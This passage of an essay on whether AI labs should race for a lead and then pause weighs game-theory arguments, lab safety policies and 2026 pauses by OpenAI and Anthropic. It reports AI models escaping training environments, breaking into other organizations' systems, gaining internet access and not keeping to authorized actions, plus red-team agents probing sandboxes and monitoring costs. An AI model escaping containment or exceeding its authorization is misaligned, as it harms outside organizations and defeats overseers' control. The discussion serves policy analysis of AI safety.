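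The pattern also seems to reverse for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. They were more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. In a simpler analysis that ignores such differences, players who were ahead made slightly more unsafe choices overall, but this wasn't significant by the usual standard either. So the experiment doesn't establish that people generally take more risks when they fall behind.

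The evidence that players respond to each other is stronger. Players had about 1.8 to 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe, depending on the analysis, if their opponent had just chosen it. This suggests that a lab that races may make its rivals race too, but doesn't prove it, because the players had already been influencing each other for several rounds by then. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the figures as the effect of one choice on the next.

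The game also leaves out most of what the plan relies on. It has no dangerous late stage for which a player could save a lead, and a setback harms only the winner. A player who falls behind can therefore gamble without endangering anyone else. The leaders of an AI lab have far more at stake than £2, but they too might take more risks if other people would suffer most of the harm.

### Whether racing makes rivals race

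Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that no country should race to build AGI, even out of self-interest. One reason is that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to race, because they may conclude that they have to race to avoid being dominated, or that an agreement to hold back has become impossible. A country that holds back can also use deterrence and offers of cooperation to discourage its rivals from racing.

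The usual case for racing treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two countries gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. This makes racing alone no better than mutual restraint. But a country whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so on these figures racing is never the worse choice if the rival's behaviour is fixed. The case for holding back therefore depends on changing what the rival does.

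Let p be the chance that the rival races if the country holds back, and q the chance that it races if the country races. Holding back has the higher expected payoff if

3(1 − p) > 3(1 − q) + q,

which is true when p is less than two-thirds of q. For example, if the rival is certain to race in response, the country should hold back as long as there is less than a two-thirds chance that the rival would have raced anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers to show only how the outcomes rank, so the two-thirds is just an illustration. The calculation does show that racing has to make a substantial difference to the rival's behaviour for their argument to work.

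#### The reply that rivals race anyway

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is unrealistic for a country to be certain that its rivals will race whatever it does, and they take no position on what it should do if it is certain. In 2025 they denied that countries were yet in a race to AGI. They pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and developers were releasing many advanced models for anyone to download. They also cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that neither China's public rhetoric nor its known investments showed that it was racing.

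This evidence is about countries and doesn't apply well to companies. Labs can compete fiercely for customers and investors even when governments spend little, and staff moving between labs may be a sign of competition. So the reply is stronger when a lab makes it about other labs than when a government makes it about China.

Fudenberg and Koh's model gives it some support too. If h is low enough and firms discount the future heavily enough, two firms that start level on the threshold race forever in every equilibrium. But h includes the danger that the firms will face later if they keep racing, as well as the risk today. So even if a defender of the plan points out that a month of work carries little risk at the early stage, that is not enough to show that a rival would refuse to slow down.

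If the reply is right, it saves only a limited form of the third premise. If a lab's rivals are already going as fast as they can, racing won't make them go faster, and slowing down will make the lab fall behind. The lab can then keep its lead by racing, but it can lengthen that lead only if it is faster than its rivals. A lab that is two months ahead and moving at the same speed as its nearest rival will still be two months ahead when the late stage begins. To extend its lead to nine months, it needs an advantage its rival can't copy, such as a much larger supply of chips.

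A lab that justifies racing by saying its rival will race no matter what should also expect the rival to race at the late stage. The lead is then harder to use, because the lab loses a month of it for every month it pauses. If the rival would instead slow down once the danger was obvious, it might also have agreed to slow down earlier, without a race.

### Keeping a lead and knowing how long it is

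A lab that does pull ahead may not keep its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways rivals can catch up. As labs use more computing power and data, each further increase may improve their models less, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to reach it. A rival can also train its own model on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation, which requires only ordinary paid access to the leading model.

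A lab could quickly lose its lead if its models were stolen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which a company at level 5 can withstand the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. They report that people generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and that a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to get a company to level 4 or 5. A lab that neglects security while racing may therefore lose its lead to whoever steals its models. States that fear being left behind might also sabotage a leading project or attack its data centres.

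On the other hand, a small head start could grow quickly if each generation of models speeds up work on the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might happen, but note that the same rapid progress would make it harder for anyone to stay in control of the AI. It would also make the lead least predictable at the late stage, when the lab needs to know how long it can slow down without losing its lead.

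Public benchmarks are a poor guide to this, because they mostly compare models that labs have released. Suppose Lab A's best public model is two months ahead of Lab B's. Inside the labs, A has a model that is one month ahead of its own public model, while B has one that is four months ahead of its own. A's true lead is then

2 + 1 − 4 = −1 month,

so A is behind, although every public ranking puts it first. If it slows down for two months because it believes the rankings, it will end up three months behind.

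In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms deploy after the same delay, so comparing their public AI models shows how far apart the firms were when they built them. This comparison can mislead a lab whose rival has sped up since then. With a delay of six months, a lab pacing at g = 1/2 may think it is level with a rival that is three months of full-speed work ahead.

A cautious lab therefore can't use all of its apparent lead. If it seems to be five months ahead but could be wrong by four months in either direction, it can be sure of staying in front only if it slows down by less than one month. To slow down by nine months and be sure of staying in front, it would need an apparent lead of more than thirteen months. If it raced to gain the extra four months, it would have taken the early risk for time it might never feel safe using.

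Independent evaluators inside the labs could reduce this uncertainty. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators would also make pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that sped up could no longer build a lead before its rival noticed. So a lab that lets them in has a better idea of how long it can slow down, but is less likely to get further ahead by racing in secret.

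## Whether a lab with a lead will slow down

The plan's fourth premise is that the lab will use its lead to slow down. In the invented example above, racing lowered the lab's total risk only if the lab was more than about 55% likely to slow down later. Nobody can measure that chance directly, because no lab has yet reached the late stage with a long lead. The closest evidence is what leading labs have promised and what they did in 2026, when both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work.

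### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development might become a race without enough time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

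The clause applies when OpenAI is behind, so it does not commit the company to slow down when it is ahead. It could still help whoever is ahead, because a careful leader could slow down for as long as it liked if every close rival made the same promise and kept it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman listed the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, among the ways OpenAI had tried to give itself the right incentives.

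The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but OpenAI may no longer intend to keep its promise to step aside. In April, Euronews (2026) reported that a new statement of the company's principles left that promise out.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise was closer to what the plan needs. It first published its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes an early explanation that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. This requirement applied whether or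 not Anthropic was ahead of its rivals.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's commitment to delay depends on its rivals. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic must delay development and deployment if it has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Anthropic also promises to delay if all its competitors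 with such models have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them.

Anthropic does not commit to delay if it is in a close race with careless rivals. It says it would strongly consider pausing even then, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

The commitment for a lab in the lead is the closest thing to a written version of the plan's second half, but it may produce less delay than the plan assumes. Suppose Anthropic were nine months ahead and stopped regarding its lead as significant once it fell to three months. It would slow down for six months rather than nine. It would then be free to return to full speed even if the safety work was unfinished, like the lab described earlier that can hold back only while it has a lead.

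The commitment may also rarely apply. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include the automation of AI research. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI. If computing power and better algorithms together would normally improve AI training 9-fold in a year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement in a year.

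Anthropic may be getting close to the policy's threshold. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason. But METR compared Anthropic's pace with its pace a year earlier, while the doubling in the policy is relative to the pace before AI contributed much. Even if Anthropic crossed the threshold, it would still need clear evidence that nobody else was about to. That would be hard to get if, as Amodei says, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

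#### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's main reason was that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

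This argument is about the risk to the world as a whole. The old policy limited the danger from Anthropic's own models, much as a constraint on imposing risk would. The new one lets Anthropic take larger risks when it believes that stopping would leave worse companies in the lead. If it continued without a lead, its case would be interpersonal, because its stated reason would be what other companies would do rather than what it would otherwise do later itself.

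GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second reason. Under the old policy, deciding that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability could force Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to reach that conclusion. This is a serious problem for anyone designing a promise to slow down, because the more a lab has to give up when a trigger is met, the more it would like to believe that the trigger has not been met.

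*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post accepts that many people still thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. Anyone who took the promise in 2023 as evidence of how the company would behave later had weaker evidence than it seemed.

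### What the labs stopped in 2026

Most of the pauses in 2026 came after AI models escaped the environments where companies were training or testing them and, in some cases, broke into other organizations' computer systems.

| Lab | What it stopped | For how long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One kind of training for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | An incident in July, and signs that a new model had dangerous hacking abilities |
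| Anthropic | Some higher-risk training | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Followed incidents involving its own models |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | A model gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended when reported on 28 September | Poor results in internal safety tests |
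| Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher safety standard, with no incident |

OpenAI explained the August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward it for doing well. Besides the July incident, OpenAI had early evidence that a model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. So the pause was partly a response to a threshold OpenAI had set in advance.

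OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations while it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). *Path to Astra* says that OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. OpenAI said that securing its research had caused "great cost and delays". Some of the cost will continue, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as running them.

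Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had stopped some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, along with outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

OpenAI's September pause covered more but ended sooner. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. After the pause, OpenAI trained its most advanced models without internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

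During this pause, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. Shelving a release loses revenue, but the lab can still use the model to develop the next one, so it may keep most of its technical lead.

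#### The delay without an incident

Anthropic's delay in November is the most relevant to the plan, because no incident forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time, so it moved pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the leading companies are, and said he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

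Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, besides delaying the model, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. This could slow the company's progress on capabilities well after January. Eadicicco (2026) adds in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.

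Anthropic has also set itself another rule as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, according to Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker*. Safety research is exempt. The rule covers the kind of work that is supposed to make the late stage dangerous, but two weeks is short, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety research.

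### Whether the pauses are evidence that a lab would give up a lead

An optimist can point out that OpenAI stopped training a valuable model twice within about two months, which people used to doubt a leading lab would ever do, and that Anthropic postponed its next model without an incident to prompt it. Both accepted delays while their competitors kept working. Amodei also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. His best example is a model called Mythos. According to Tech Trenches, he wrote in October that Anthropic had held it back from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months.

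That is better evidence for the fourth premise than any of OpenAI's pauses. But Amodei made the claim months afterwards, while defending his company against criticism. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that Anthropic made sacrifices in the choices on Amodei's list, though he thinks that in several cases other considerations left it no alternative. If a lab has a strong reason of its own to hold a model back, its doing so is little evidence of what it would do without that reason.

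The same problem affects the pauses that followed incidents. A lab whose models are attacking other companies faces lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, so it might stop even if its leaders cared only about profit. If a factory's owners close it for two weeks after a fire to repair the wiring, that doesn't show they would run it at half speed for a year while a competitor took their customers.

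OpenAI's pauses also differ from a late-stage pause in what the lab is waiting for. OpenAI could find weaknesses in its research environments, repair them and resume training. At the late stage, a lab may have to wait until researchers know how to make a very capable system pursue the right goals, and nobody may be able to say how long that will take. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, whereas the plan's supporters envision a lab giving up months, perhaps without knowing whether the delay is working.

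Anthropic's November delay avoids some of these objections, but it is short. If its lead was three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it, or less if other work on the model continued. Anthropic also kept selling its existing products and had released new versions of two models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. WPXI reports that shares in Anthropic, which had gone public eleven days earlier, rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches warns against reading too much into the rise, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. But if investors rewarded the delay, or at least tolerated it, it is a weak test of whether a lab will accept a large loss.

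Taken at face value, the delay also supports the earlier objection that a lab able to restrain itself has no need to race, since Anthropic slowed down with rivals close behind. A defender of the plan can answer that a year's delay would require a much longer lead. That may be true, but then a six-week delay is poor evidence that a lab would accept a year-long one.

Whether a lab slows down also depends on what its leaders believe about being first. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed the comment that "you can't do safety from second place" among the company's questionable acts. Someone who believes this will find it hard to let a rival catch up, however large the lead was at the start. Amodei takes the milder view, in a footnote to his November essay, that a company can still influence others for the better when it is not in front, though less strongly.

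Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has promised to stop if AI cannot be built safely, but does not explain why he would notice this or why he would then stop. The objection is fair, and the pauses do not answer it, because they show only that both companies can stop when someone finds a fault the companies know how to repair.

### What would make the promise credible

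The record is inconclusive about whether a lab with a lead would slow down, so anyone deciding whether to accept more risk now would want a promise to do so that the lab could not easily break. That promise needs a trigger the lab has set in advance, a judge outside the lab, a penalty for breaking it, and terms that would still bind the lab under new leaders.

#### A trigger fixed in advance

Without a trigger, a lab can always decide that the dangerous stage has not started yet. OpenAI's Charter mentions a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but only as an example, and OpenAI never defined which projects are value-aligned and safety-conscious. It would have to judge whether a competitor was close enough to success and whether its project qualified, just when OpenAI had the most to lose by admitting that the competitor deserved to win.

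Anthropic defines a highly capable model in much more detail, but it revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic does not say how many months make a lead significant. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached the framework's thresholds. The new rules may well be stricter, but outsiders can't rely on a trigger that a lab can rewrite just as its models approach it.

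OpenAI has a good small-scale example of a rule for pausing. When its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Nobody has to decide at that moment whether the delay is worth the money. A comparable rule for the late stage might require a lab to halt training whenever it could not show that a model was safe. But that would stop the company's main project, so the pressure to find an exception would be far greater.

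#### An outside judge

Even a clear trigger does little if the lab decides for itself whether the trigger has been met. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision about whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other developers' systems are dangerous anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission. This safeguard is useful because that claim is the most tempting excuse for not slowing down, but both bodies are part of Anthropic.

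Outside reviewers have less power. Anthropic must get an external review of its risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out important information. The reviewers may publish their criticism, and Anthropic may go ahead despite it.

In September, Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and OpenAI made a similar pledge. Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators, but Mowshowitz says neither company is giving them the full access it promised, partly because each wants to protect its intellectual property. Even with full access, evaluators could only tell the public that a lab had broken its word, not make it stop.

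Evaluators could still check whether a slowdown had happened at all. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. An evaluator who knew the training schedule could confirm both dates.

#### A cost for breaking it

A penalty works only if it is large enough, and if someone is likely to notice the breach. Suppose a lab would gain $10 billion by going back to full speed, and there is a 50% chance that anyone will find out. If the lab cares only about money, a penalty will deter it only if

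0.5 × penalty > $10 billion,

which means a penalty of more than $20 billion. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty has to be above $100 billion. So evaluators can make a promise more credible even if they have no power to punish anyone, by making it more likely that others will.

The penalties are currently mostly informal. Anthropic's policy is voluntary and sets no fine for breaking it. It relies mainly on publicity to discourage breaches. Anthropic shares complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report breaches anonymously, and pays for a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its procedures.

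Employees may also be able to pressure a lab to slow down. In July 2026, employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and a lab has some reason to listen to employees who are hard to replace. But if many of them own shares, they also have a reason to want the lab to stay ahead.

Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it had chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. Investors can sue over false statements, so the delay is more likely to be real. The disclosure doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything in future, and Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow it relative to its competitors.

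#### A rule that survives new leaders

The late stage may come years after the lab starts racing, when different people are in charge. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to the policy, and the board can approve them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last six months. Its promise not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards lasted about 29 months. Amodei was chief executive throughout, and the promise still did not survive a change in the competition. A similar promise is unlikely to survive a change of leadership as well.

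OpenAI has changed even its mission statement. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who did not make its earlier promises and may not want to give up profit to keep them.

A law could do better on all four counts. Legislators can specify the trigger, a regulator can decide whether a lab has met it, courts can impose penalties, and the law stays in force when a chief executive leaves. Amodei has called for regulators with the power to block training and internal use of models that they consider too dangerous. According to Tech Trenches, he also wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Congress could repeal such a law, and foreign labs might ignore it. But a law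 that slowed all American labs equally would let each of them slow down without falling behind the others, which would remove much of their reason to race for a lead first.
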